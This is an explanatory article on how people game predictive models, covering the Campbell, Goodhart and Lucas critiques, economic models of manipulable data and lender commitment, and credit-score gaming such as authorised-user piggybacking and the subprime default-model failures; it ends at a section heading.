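# Data manipulation and the gaming of predictive models, from credit scores to AI systems

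## What does it mean to game a predictive model?

Banks, welfare offices, schools and search engines use data to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a borrower will repay. Gaming such an estimate means changing the data so that the estimate is more favourable, without changing the thing it estimates. In an early case, around 1970, contractors in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, taught children who had fallen behind at school. Their pay depended on how far each child's score rose on an achievement test, and they taught the children the answers to questions that would be on the final test. According to Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, the contractors argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, but most people found this scandalous.

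A *predictor* is a formula or trained model that uses observed data to estimate an unknown *outcome*, which in Texarkana was what a child had learned. A *feature* is one observed input to the predictor, here the test score. A *decision rule* turns the prediction into a payment, a loan, a benefit, a rank or a mark. Texarkana's predictor, which counted a bigger gain in score as more learning, was crude enough to overlook, but a credit model has the same structure with more features.

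*Manipulation*, or gaming, means changing a feature to get a better decision without changing the outcome that the feature stands for. *Improvement* means changing a feature in a way that also changes the outcome, as when a child learns arithmetic and scores higher as a result. The two can be hard to tell apart. Campbell noted that people were still arguing over whether tutors should be allowed to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. Such practice probably teaches some arithmetic and some test-taking.

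Gaming can also make the outcome worse, rather than leave it unchanged. A researcher told the University of Bonn (2023) in an interview that the French government in colonial Hanoi paid rat catchers for every tail they handed in. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people set up rat farms. The feature, the number of tails handed in, improved, while the outcome, the number of rats in the city, if anything got worse.

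Gaming is possible only when a model uses one feature as a stand-in for something else. The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky start from this point in a law-review article on the gaming of algorithms. An office with too few visas can choose applicants by lottery, or by merit or need. Applicants gain nothing in a lottery by looking more deserving. If the office chooses by merit, it has to rely on some visible sign of merit, and applicants can work on improving that sign.

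### Three things a borrower can do

Suppose that a lender's predictor uses income, savings and existing debt. The applicants below are invented.

A loan applicant who earns 45,000 a year but writes 60,000 on the form is misreporting. The income feature is false, and her ability to repay has not changed.

Another applicant writes nothing false. He borrows 5,000 from his brother, has it in his account when the bank draws up his statement, and gives it back a week later. The statement is accurate, but he has changed his behaviour in a way that raises his balance, the feature the model uses, without changing the outcome it predicts.

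The last applicant spends a year paying off her car loan. This lowers both her recorded debt and the chance that one bad month will make her miss a payment. Because she has changed the outcome itself, a lender who now approves her is not making a mistake.

The false income and the borrowed savings are both manipulation, although only the false income is a lie. Repaying the car loan is improvement. The lender cannot tell manipulation from improvement by the features alone, because 5,000 borrowed from a brother looks the same as 5,000 of the applicant's own money.

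Intent doesn't settle whether someone is gaming a model either. Suppose people with few open credit lines repay more often because careful people open few of them. Someone who learns this and closes two accounts in good faith does not become a careful person by doing so. The number of credit lines predicted repayment without causing it, so changing that number doesn't make repayment more likely, whatever the borrower intended. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) presents a small formal problem with the same structure, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

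Bambauer and Zarsky instead sort the moves by tactic. People can avoid an algorithm, alter its inputs, or obfuscate, which roughly means burying the signal in noise. Designers respond by disclosing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often, or relying on features that people find hard to change. These categories help readers follow the contest between the two sides, but they do not separate manipulation from improvement, since paying off a car loan also alters an input. Bambauer and Zarsky also see a benefit in gaming, because it gives people control over how others judge them, so calling something gaming need not be an accusation.

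### Who moves the feature

The obvious suspect is the person whom the predictor judges. Often somebody else does it.

An intermediary who enters the data, such as a loan broker, clerk, teacher or police officer, may have a reason to manipulate it. A broker who earns a commission on each approved loan has a reason to round up a borrower's income, and the borrower may never find out. The Texarkana contractors are another example, because they gained a good deal from the payments while the children they prepared for the test gained nothing from them.

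The body that publishes the figures can also mislead without falsifying any of them. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) gives mock advice to a "trapped" administrator who needs a success whether or not the programme works. He suggests starting the programme in the worst year and the worst district. Figures that vary by chance will, on average, be less bad the year after, and the administrator can take credit for the improvement.

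Finally, an outsider may profit from the result without being its subject, recorder or publisher. In credit, one example is someone who sells forged payslips.

These parties differ in *manipulation cost*, which is the money, effort or risk it takes to change a feature by a given amount. A broker filling in a loan application can add 10,000 to the borrower's stated income in a second. Threatening the borrower with prosecution does little to stop the broker, so a lender who is wrong about which party is manipulating the data will probably build the wrong defence.

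### Gamed decisions, corrupted training data and ordinary error

The gaming described so far happens at the time of decision. When one applicant overstates her income, the lender makes one bad loan, but the predictor doesn't change. People can also manipulate the past records used to fit the predictor, called its *training data*.

Suppose most past applicants who reported an income of 60,000 really earned 45,000. A model fitted to those records will associate a reported 60,000 with the repayment habits of people who earn 45,000. Its predictions will be about right for applicants who exaggerate, but it will underrate honest applicants who do earn 60,000. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, for instance if a branch manager extends bad loans so that they never count as defaults. The two kinds of gaming reinforce each other, because every gamed application becomes training data when the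 lender refits the model on recent records. This is why it is useful to have *clean data*, meaning data collected before anyone had a reason to manipulate it.

Features can also be wrong, or stop predicting, for reasons unrelated to gaming. A typist who mistypes incomes errs upward about as often as downward. In a recession, more people default at every level of income, and they would do so even if the lender had never built a model. Gaming differs from both because it shifts features towards values that bring a favourable decision, and people would have no reason to do it if that decision brought no reward.

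This can be hard to see in a real series of figures. Campbell's main example is Connecticut, where traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955. The governor, Abraham Ribicoff, cracked down on speeding, deaths fell to 284, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Nobody had altered the records, but deaths had always fluctuated from year to year, and the governor had acted after an unusually bad year, so some fall was likely whatever he did. Campbell and a colleague compared Connecticut with four similar states over several years and concluded that the crackdown had some effect.

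In Campbell's contrasting example from Chicago, recorded petty larceny rose sharply when Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police. Wilson had predicted the rise because he was also reforming the record-keeping, and many complaints had previously gone unrecorded. If anything, the earlier figures were more suspect, since they lacked the upward trend Campbell would have expected. The homicide count hardly changed, which suggests that some records are much harder to manipulate than others.

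### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

Three scholars described the general pattern in the 1970s. They made rather different claims, which readers now tend to treat as the same.

Campbell wrote about social indicators, the statistics by which governments judge their programmes. The passage that others quote, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), contains what he called a pair of "pessimistic laws", which he limited, at least in the first instance, to the United States. He wrote that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that the indicator will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Both happened in Texarkana, where the test stopped measuring what children knew and the teaching got worse.

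Campbell's best evidence, which he admitted was mostly anecdotal, compares Chicago's vote count with its census. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census figures for much until recently.

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target monetary aggregates, which are measures of how much money is in circulation, in the hope of controlling inflation. Each country chose the aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes what followed in a first-person account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) without giving its origin. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the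 aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Campbell's point about Connecticut also applies to Goodhart's observation. If a bank picks the aggregate with the best record, part of that record is probably luck that won't last. The chosen aggregates would therefore probably disappoint more than the others even if nobody had responded to the targets. Goodhart's account does not separate this effect from the effect of people responding, so the episode that prompted his law is weaker evidence for it than it looks, though the law may well be right.

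Robert Lucas, an American economist, did supply an analysis. The models that Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), attacked have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x the outside forces on it, including policy, and e random shocks. The numbers θ describe how people behave, and economists estimated them from past data. To compare two policies, they put different values of x into the equation and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. If the policy changes, their best decisions change too, so θ depends on the rule the government follows.

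His treatment of inflation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, because each of them partly mistakes a general rise for better demand for its own product:

output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years and everyone expects that to continue. In years when it reaches 4 per cent, output is above trend by 2b. A statistician will find a stable relationship between inflation and output, and may advise the government to aim for 4 per cent every year. Once people expect 4 per cent, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero and the extra output is gone. The old data could not have shown this, because expected inflation had never changed.

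Lucas acknowledged that forecasters who kept adjusting their equations to recent errors did well over short periods. He also allowed that θ could drift for reasons other than people's adaptation, such as changes in technology. He thought a government that changed its rules openly had some hope of predicting the response, but that no model could predict the response to arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

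In Lucas's argument, unlike Campbell's, nobody cheats. The firms look after their own business without trying to fool the statistician, and the statistical relationship still fails. Goodhart's view is somewhere between the two. He thought that his law contained the core of Lucas's argument and was more general, because it also covers the authorities, who may change their own behaviour or overlook other people's manipulation to show that they have met their target.

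### The popular wording, and who came first

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It appears in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

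The new wording changed the claim. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. That could happen through honest hard work, without gaming. Hoskin's "every" is also stronger than the evidence supports. Campbell named the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune, and wanted people to study why.

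Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law "arguably" has priority over Goodhart's. Manheim (2020) says more firmly in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell had the idea first and Goodhart arrived at it later, independently. Jeff Rodamar also concluded in 2018 that Campbell was first. The dates support this. Campbell presented a version of his paper at Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, a year before Goodhart presented his in Sydney. Campbell had already published most of the idea in 1969, when he warned that public use of social indicators would bring politically motivated changes in record keeping, and that the indicators would tend to become the goal.

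Campbell came before Goodhart, but Lucas is harder to date. His paper came out in 1976, though the newest works it cites are from 1973, so he may well have written it before either of the others spoke. He did not claim the idea as his own. He wrote that the essay contained little that was not already implicit in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and, "still earlier", Frank Knight, whose book dates from 1921. Probably no one can be identified as the first to think that people respond to the policies others set for them.

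## Why does a predictor lose accuracy once people respond to it?

A predictor can stay accurate even when everyone games it. If every loan applicant overstates monthly income by exactly 200 pounds, a lender who knows this can subtract 200 from each stated income and predict as accurately as before. The predictor loses accuracy when some people overstate by more than others and the lender cannot tell who they are.

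### A shift that everyone makes, and a shift that varies

Suppose a lender wants to know how much each applicant could repay per month, in hundreds of pounds. Let x be the money the applicant really has left after paying the bills, and suppose for simplicity that x equals the outcome exactly. Across applicants x has a variance of 4, which means that a typical applicant is about 200 pounds away from the average. The lender sees only a reported figure, and computes

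score = a + b × (reported figure).

In clean data, the intercept a = 0 and the slope b = 1 predict perfectly. Now the lender announces this rule. An applicant who raises the reported figure by m gains b × m points of score, at a manipulation cost of c × m²/2. The applicant keeps raising the figure until the cost of one more unit, c × m, equals the gain from it, b, so m = b/c.

If everyone has c = 0.4, everyone adds 2.5. The lender lowers the intercept by 2.5 and again predicts perfectly.

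Suppose instead that half the applicants have c = 1 and half have c = 0.25, perhaps because they know an accountant who will help, and that c is unrelated to x. At b = 1, the first group adds 1 and the second adds 4. The mean shift is still 2.5, but the shifts now have a variance of 2.25. A lender who keeps the old intercept has a mean squared error of 2.5² + 2.25 = 8.5, which is worse than the error of 4 from giving every applicant the same average score. Correcting the intercept reduces the error to 2.25, the lowest that changing the intercept alone can achieve.

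A predictor can lose accuracy when people inflate what they report by different amounts, because the same report can then come from different true values. Suppose an applicant reports 10, and she either has 9 and added 1 or has 6 and added 4. Subtracting the average shift of 2.5 gives an estimate of 7.5, which is off by 1.5 in either case.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call x the "natural action", meaning what a person would show if nothing depended on it, and call how readily the person changes it "gaming ability", which here is 1/c. They show that as the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. They also point out that one user of a score can make it less accurate for another. Suppose landlords begin to use the lender's score, doubling what each point is worth to an applicant.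 At b = 1, the two groups now add 2 and 8. The variance of the shift rises from 2.25 to 9, and so does the lender's error after correcting the intercept, although the lender has changed nothing else.

### Retraining until the rule stops changing

A lender who notices the problem will probably refit the model on the new applications. People with cheap manipulation are over-represented among those who report unusually high figures, so a high report is now worth less than it appears. The slope that best predicts x from the manipulated reports is

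new slope = 4 / (4 + 2.25b²),

where b is the slope that applicants were responding to. At b = 1 this gives 0.64.

But once the lender announces 0.64, people gain less from manipulation and do less of it. The reports become more reliable, and the next refit gives 0.81. The higher slope encourages more manipulation, and the next refit gives 0.73. With further refits, the swings shrink and the slope settles near 0.757, where refitting returns the slope already in use. This is the *stable rule*, and its error is about 0.97.

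Retraining doesn't always settle like this. If the people who can manipulate more easily had a cost of 1/13 instead of 1/4, retraining would end up alternating between slopes of roughly 0.87 and 0.13. A stable rule would still exist, with a slope of about 0.40, but a lender who only refitted the model each year would never reach it.

### Committing to a flatter rule

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that the stable rule is not the best rule available, even though it is the best one for the data it produces. A lender who can choose a slope in advance and keep to it should choose a lower slope than the stable rule's.

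In the example, once the intercept is right, the mean squared error at slope b is

4(1 − b)² + 2.25b⁴.

The term 4(1 − b)² is the error from giving real differences in x too little weight. The rest of the error comes from gaming, and it contains b⁴ because the slope enters twice. A steeper rule makes people's shifts differ more, and it also multiplies those differences when it turns reports into scores. The total error is smallest at b = 2/3, where it is 0.89.

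| Lender's choice | Slope | Mean squared error | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Clean-data rule, old intercept | 1 | 8.5 | 0.64 |
| Clean-data rule, corrected intercept | 1 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| Stable rule | 0.757 | 0.97 | 0.757 |
| Committed rule | 0.667 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Frankel and Kartik explain the result by splitting the error into information loss, which remains even if the lender makes the best possible use of the reports, and misallocation, the extra error from using them in any other way. At the stable rule misallocation is zero, and a small move away from the rule adds very little of it. Information loss is 0.97 there, and it starts to fall as soon as the lender lowers the slope, because people then have less reason to manipulate. Lowering the slope from 0.757 to 0.727 reduces information loss by nearly 0.06 and raises misallocation by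 only 0.01. Total error keeps falling until the slope reaches 2/3.

Keeping to the committed rule is hard because the lender's own data will make a steeper rule look better. An analyst who refits the model on applications made under the slope of 2/3 will find that a slope of 0.80 predicts those applications better, reducing the error from 0.89 to 0.80. But if the lender switched, the next applicants would respond to the steeper rule, and the error would rise to 1.08.

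Competition may prevent a lender from committing to underuse credit data. Frankel and Kartik expect that a bank that does so will lose out to banks that use the data fully, so that a competitive market ends up at the stable rule. They make the same point about colleges and admission tests. Committing therefore suits a dominant search engine or a government better than one bank among fifty, unless a regulator imposes the flatter rule on all banks.

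In the example, the committed rule's error is only about 9 per cent lower than the stable rule's. As long as gaming ability is unrelated to x, the committed slope never falls below about 79 per cent of the stable one, however easy manipulation becomes. Most of the improvement over the rule fitted to clean data comes from simply refitting the rule and correcting its intercept.

The gain can be much larger when the people with low x are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also sell lower-quality products. In an extreme case, the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the feature, while the committed rule is almost perfect. The opposite pattern is plausible for exams, where well-prepared students also tend to have better access to coaching. In the lender's example, the best slope happens to be 2/3 whatever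 the correlation between x and gaming ability, but the error falls to 0.44 if that correlation is 0.5 and rises to 1.33 if it is −0.5.

### When the ability to game is worth knowing

All this assumes the lender cares only about x. A college might also want students who are good at preparing for tests, since they will sit more of them. Frankel and Kartik therefore let the designer aim at a weighted average of the natural action and gaming ability. If the two are uncorrelated, the best rule is steeper than the stable one when the weight on gaming ability exceeds a threshold. With the response used in the example, m = b/c, the threshold is about 0.38.

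*Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, as one would expect if wealthy families paid for preparation. Yet the entrance exam scores better predicted how students later did at college. Presumably the preparation taught something useful, or the family resources behind it continued to help students at college. Either way, higher stakes can make a score better at predicting the outcome the university cares about, even while making it a worse measure of ability before coaching.

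### Default models, and making everyone manipulate

Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* applies this way of thinking to loan default. In their model, a borrower repays with probability F(a + bx), where F converts any number into a probability. The lender posts an intercept and slope, predicts each borrower's chance of repaying, and sets an interest rate at which it expects to earn the risk-free return. Borrowers manipulate x to get a lower rate.

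Goodhart's law holds here in a qualified form. If a lender posts the coefficients estimated from clean data and later refits, it will get the same coefficients back only if the feature's slope, b, was zero. In that case the feature has no predictive power and earns nobody a better rate, so nobody has a reason to manipulate it. If b is positive, the refitted intercept or slope must be lower, or both. The same is true of any stable rule, meaning one that refitting leaves unchanged, though its slope can't fall to zero. If it did, people would stop manipulating, and refitting on their honest reports would restore the original slope.

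Unlike in the worked example, the slope may rise. Suppose the risk-free rate is zero and the lender recovers half of a defaulted loan. A borrower who raises the predicted chance of repayment from 50 to 60 per cent cuts the interest rate from 50 to 33 per cent. Going from 80 to 90 per cent cuts it only from 12.5 to 5.6 per cent. Weak borrowers therefore have more to gain and manipulate more, which brings the reported figures closer together. The same difference in repayment now corresponds to a smaller difference in reported figures, so a refitted model has a steeper slope and a much lower intercept.

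Gamba and Hennessy's more surprising result is that a lender sometimes does best by encouraging manipulation. This happens when borrowers can manipulate only by a fixed amount or not at all. Suppose that in the worked example the only manipulation available is to add exactly 2 to the reported figure, and that this now costs half the applicants 1 and the other half 2.4. The manipulation raises the score by 2b.

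At b = 1 the step is worth 2, so only the first group takes it. The lender can't tell who did, and the error is 1 even with the right intercept. Refitting leads to a stable slope of 0.8 and an error of 0.8. But if the lender raises the slope to 1.2, the step is worth 2.4 and everyone takes it. Every report is then too high by exactly 2, which the lender can subtract. The remaining error of 0.16 comes from using a slope of 1.2 where 1 would be ideal.

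Frankel and Kartik's flattening result doesn't apply when borrowers can only shift by a fixed step. It relies on people's shifts spreading further apart as the rule gets steeper, as they always do when m = b/c. With a fixed step, a lender can remove the differences between shifts by making the rule flat enough that nobody moves or steep enough that everybody does. Gamba and Hennessy find that a flat rule is best when the feature is a weak predictor, and a steep one when it is a strong predictor. If even the borrower with the least to gain takes the step, everyone's shift is the same, and lowering the intercept restores all the accuracy of clean data.

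This result is probably fragile, because it requires a trick that has a natural maximum size and is easy enough that everyone uses it. An honest applicant who refuses to take the step also gets a score 2.4 points too low, because the lender's correction assumes that he took it.

Gamba and Hennessy also simulated borrowers whose costs rise with the square of the shift, as in the original example, and were surprised to find the stable and committed models almost identical. This is probably because every borrower in the simulation has the same cost parameter, c = 1. Weak borrowers still shift more than strong ones, but predictably, so very little information is lost and there is little for commitment to recover.

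### Machine learning and penalised regression

*Penalised regression* is a common way to fit machine-learning models, which often use many features. It limits the size of the slopes to keep the model from fitting noise in the training data. Ridge regression caps the sum of the squared slopes, and lasso caps the sum of their absolute values. Smaller slopes also give people less reason to manipulate their features, so the penalty might protect against gaming too.

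Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, calculate how much manipulation biases predictions. Suppose shifting any feature by m costs each person c × m²/2. People then shift a feature with slope b by b/c, which raises the prediction by b²/c. Across all features, the prediction rises by the sum of squared slopes divided by c. If ridge regression caps the sum of squared slopes at t, and the cap binds, every prediction is too high by t/c. Lasso, which caps the sum of absolute slopes, has a similar link to a cost that is negligible up to a shift of one unit and prohibitive beyond it. Everyone then moves every feature by about one unit, and the bias equals the sum of the absolute slopes.

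A tighter penalty therefore reduces the bias, but it also discards real information. If the lender knows the costs, it can instead keep the slopes unchanged and lower the intercept by t/c. Hennessy and Goodhart add that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on a held-back part of the training data, fails to detect the bias because nobody in that data has responded to the model.

The right correction depends on what deters manipulation. In company accounts, adding a million to profits is presumably riskier for a small firm than for a large one, so the deterrent may depend on the percentage change. People then inflate their figures in proportion to the truth, and the correction is to lower the slopes. Suppose the slope would be 1 without manipulation, and an applicant with true figure x incurs a penalty of m²/(2x) for adding m. If the lender announces a slope of p, the applicant adds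 p × x and reports (1 + p) × x. To recover x, the lender needs p(1 + p) = 1, which gives p of about 0.62.

Hennessy and Goodhart's general procedure covers both cases. For each candidate set of coefficients, the statistician works out how people would respond, changes the clean training data to match, and measures the error on the changed data. The statistician then chooses the set with the lowest error. This is commitment in the sense used above, because the statistician evaluates each rule under the behaviour it would cause.

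Even when the lender corrects perfectly for manipulation, applicants still spend money on it and gain nothing. An applicant who stopped alone would be worse off, because the lender marks everyone down by the expected amount. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will choose a lighter penalty than is best for society. The same tension arises in the lender's example, where applicants spend 1.25b² on average, or about 0.56 at the committed slope of 2/3. If the lender gave this spending the same weight as its own squared error, it would lower the slope to about 0.59.

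Averaging several models also reduces the waste. Suppose one model has a slope of 1 on income and 0 on savings, and another has the reverse. With c = 1, each applicant spends 0.5 on manipulation under either model alone. The average of the two models has a slope of 0.5 on each feature, so each applicant spends only 0.25.

### What the results assume

These results require the lender to know what manipulation costs. Suppose it has committed to b = 2/3 and a website then halves everybody's cost, which doubles all the shifts. The lender's intercept is now wrong and the reports are noisier, so the error rises from 0.89 to about 3.5, not far below the 4 it would get by ignoring the feature. Correcting the intercept reduces the error to 2.2. Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections assume that costs are both known and the same for everyone. When costs differ, as in the lender's example, correcting the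 intercept doesn't remove the noise. Estimating costs from data is a separate problem, as is choosing the weights when people can manipulate many features at once.

The models also assume that people know the rule and respond to it rationally. If nobody responds, the committed lender subtracts a shift that never happened and gives too little weight to honest reports. Its error is then about 1.7, while the clean-data rule would have made none. The error may be larger when only some applicants know the rule than when all or none do, because applicants then also differ in a way the lender can't see.

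A linear rule is another simplification. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for a talk on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, say that curved rules can typically do better, though a linear rule is easier to verify and to commit to. Many real decisions have a cut-off, so only people who can cross it have a reason to respond. A maximum value also causes problems, because an examiner can't rank students who all push their marks up to 100, even if they are equally good at gaming the test.

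Finally, the lender's example assumes that all of the borrowers' effort is manipulation. If some of the effort raised x itself, part of the shift would be real, and subtracting that part would punish people for becoming better borrowers. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who values the effort should make the rule steeper, which may reverse their advice to flatten it.

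## How have borrowers, lenders and bond issuers gamed credit models?

In the lender's example, every applicant could change the one feature that counted. A real credit score combines many features, and some are far harder to change than others. Fair, Isaac, the American company behind the FICO score, installed its first scorecards in 1958. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, describes them as sheets of cardboard printed with points. A clerk asked the applicant a fixed set of questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them up. Management set the total needed for a loan.

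Fair, Isaac's analysts set the points by collecting past borrowers' ledger cards from loan offices and comparing each borrower's details at the time of application with how the loan turned out. The cards covered only people the offices had lent to, so the points described applicants whom a loan officer had already approved. This became important decades later, when loan officers began examining applicants less closely.

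Later scores work in much the same way with more data. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. The staff took about 300,000 records from TransUnion, a credit bureau, which collects people's borrowing histories from lenders. An algorithm added features from a list of 312, such as the age of the oldest account, as long as they helped to separate people who later fell 90 days behind from people who paid. The score is a percentile, so someone with a score of 25 is ahead of about a quarter of the population.

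A borrower with some cash can lower a card balance in a day, but a missed payment is harder to remove. Although nobody can backdate a new card, people found they could fake a longer credit history by renting someone else's old account.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

An *authorised user* can spend on someone else's card account without owing the debt. In the 1970s, many American women could not get credit because lenders reported a couple's accounts under the husband's name alone. Regulation B, a federal rule in force since 1975, therefore requires lenders to report a spouse who is an authorised user, and to consider such accounts when the spouse applies for credit.

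Lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses. The rule does not appear to require lenders to report authorised users other than spouses, as the trade association America's Credit Unions notes in *Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting*. The account's whole history also went onto the new user's record, including the years before that person joined.

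From 2007, companies sold a service known as *piggybacking*. A customer with poor credit paid a fee, and the company gave a share of it to a stranger with a good account, who added the customer as an authorised user. The customer never received a card or an account number, but their credit record now showed years of punctual payments that the stranger had made.

Fair, Isaac had always treated authorised-user accounts like any others, and responded by giving them less weight in the FICO score. Ignoring them was awkward, because a rule required lenders to consider spouses' accounts, and lenders could not tell which accounts those were. The rule applies only to lenders, however, and a rival score, VantageScore, left authorised-user accounts out altogether. When Avery and colleagues wrote in 2010, the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the companies selling the service.

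To measure how much piggybacking could raise a score, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 real credit records. The imaginary account dated from March 1987, had a limit of 15,000 dollars and a balance of one dollar, and had never had a late payment. The average score rose by 6.9 points. Piggybacking helped most when the model had little information about a person. People whose own oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from an average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, those with the weakest scores, moved up into the next category, but only 7.9 per cent of subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments did.

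These are upper estimates, because the imaginary account was better than most that a company could find, and the study did not count how many people bought one. Authorised-user accounts may still be useful as a feature, since many authorised users share household finances with the account holder, whose habits may help predict theirs.

Avery and colleagues refitted the model without authorised-user accounts, and its result on a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or short histories, who also have the most to gain from piggybacking. Dropping the accounts lowered the scores of authorised users with few accounts of their own by about 5 points on average, whether or not they had paid to be added to a stranger's account. The records date from 2003 and 2004, before companies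 began selling access to strangers' accounts. Once that began, authorised-user accounts were presumably less useful for prediction than this comparison suggests.

### False statements on the form

Borrowers can also lie on their applications. *Applications of Credit Scoring Models* (Chong, 2016) simulated good and bad borrowers, with some of the bad ones exaggerating their answers. In the simulation, errors from false answers can accumulate as the form gets longer, until the larger model predicts worse than a smaller one, although a lender would normally expect a longer form to give a more accurate score. Checking answers is worthwhile only up to a point, and some liars can adjust their answers to get past the checks.

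American mortgage lenders often didn't ask borrowers to prove their income and assets. The share of subprime loans with limited or no such documentation rose from about 25 per cent in 1997 to about 45 per cent in 2006. From 2003 onwards, default models made larger errors on these loans than on fully documented ones. This could be because borrowers were lying about their incomes, or because lenders had stopped asking for information that the models didn't use anyway.

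### Leaving out what the model does not see

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue for the second explanation. They distinguish *hard information*, such as a credit score, which anyone can verify, from *soft information*, such as a loan officer's sense that an applicant may soon lose her job. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to collect both. But lenders increasingly sold their loans to be pooled and turned into bonds, a process called *securitisation*. Investors could check only the hard information, so they paid the same for two loans with the same score. Lenders therefore earned nothing extra by collecting soft information on the loans they sold.

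Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people with a score of 600 apply for loans, that 20 of them would default, and that a careful loan officer can spot 12 of those 20. If the lender rejects those 12, it makes 88 loans and has 8 defaults, a rate of about 9 per cent. A model fitted to those loans will estimate a 9 per cent risk of default at a score of 600. If the lender then stops interviewing people and lends to all 100, the default rate is 20 per cent, even though every score is still correct and no applicant has changed anything.

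Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, a period when the securitised share of new subprime loans rose from about 30 per cent to almost 85 per cent. If lenders were using less soft information, hard information should explain more of the variation in the interest rates they charged. The FICO score and the *loan-to-value ratio* (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home) together explained about 3 per cent of that variation in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, and this happened faster at low scores, where a loan officer's judgement should matter most.

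Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and other terms of the loan. They kept its coefficients fixed and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, compared with a prediction of about 6 per cent. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. When they ran the same kind of test within the early period, predicting defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

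Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, and then also added the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known.

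| Year of loan | Error of the 1997–2000 model | Error after refitting each year | Error after refitting, with later house prices known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

House prices explain much of the 2006 error, and less than a quarter of the original error remains. This remainder may understate the effect of lenders' behaviour, because a model refitted on recent loans has already absorbed some of it. It may also overstate the effect, because a state average doesn't reflect the steeper price falls in some towns.

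Rajan and colleagues checked whether borrowers had inflated their scores, for instance by piggybacking, using data on a separate set of loans that included scores from after the loan was made. A temporarily inflated score should drop back afterwards. Such drops within a year were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model had made its worst errors on borrowers with low scores. This is evidence against score manipulation as the main cause of the errors, though the test could not detect inflation that lasted longer than a year.

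The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes the lenders' incentive more sharply. Lenders gained by making loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggested they were bad. One such unreported characteristic is a "silent second" mortgage. A buyer borrows 160,000 against a house worth 200,000, and the file correctly shows a loan-to-value ratio of 80 per cent for that loan. The buyer also borrows the other 40,000 from a second lender, so has put in no money, but nobody tells the investors. Among loans made after 2005, those at exactly 80 per cent, which were the most likely to come with a silent second, defaulted more often than expected.

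### Models that fail without securitisation

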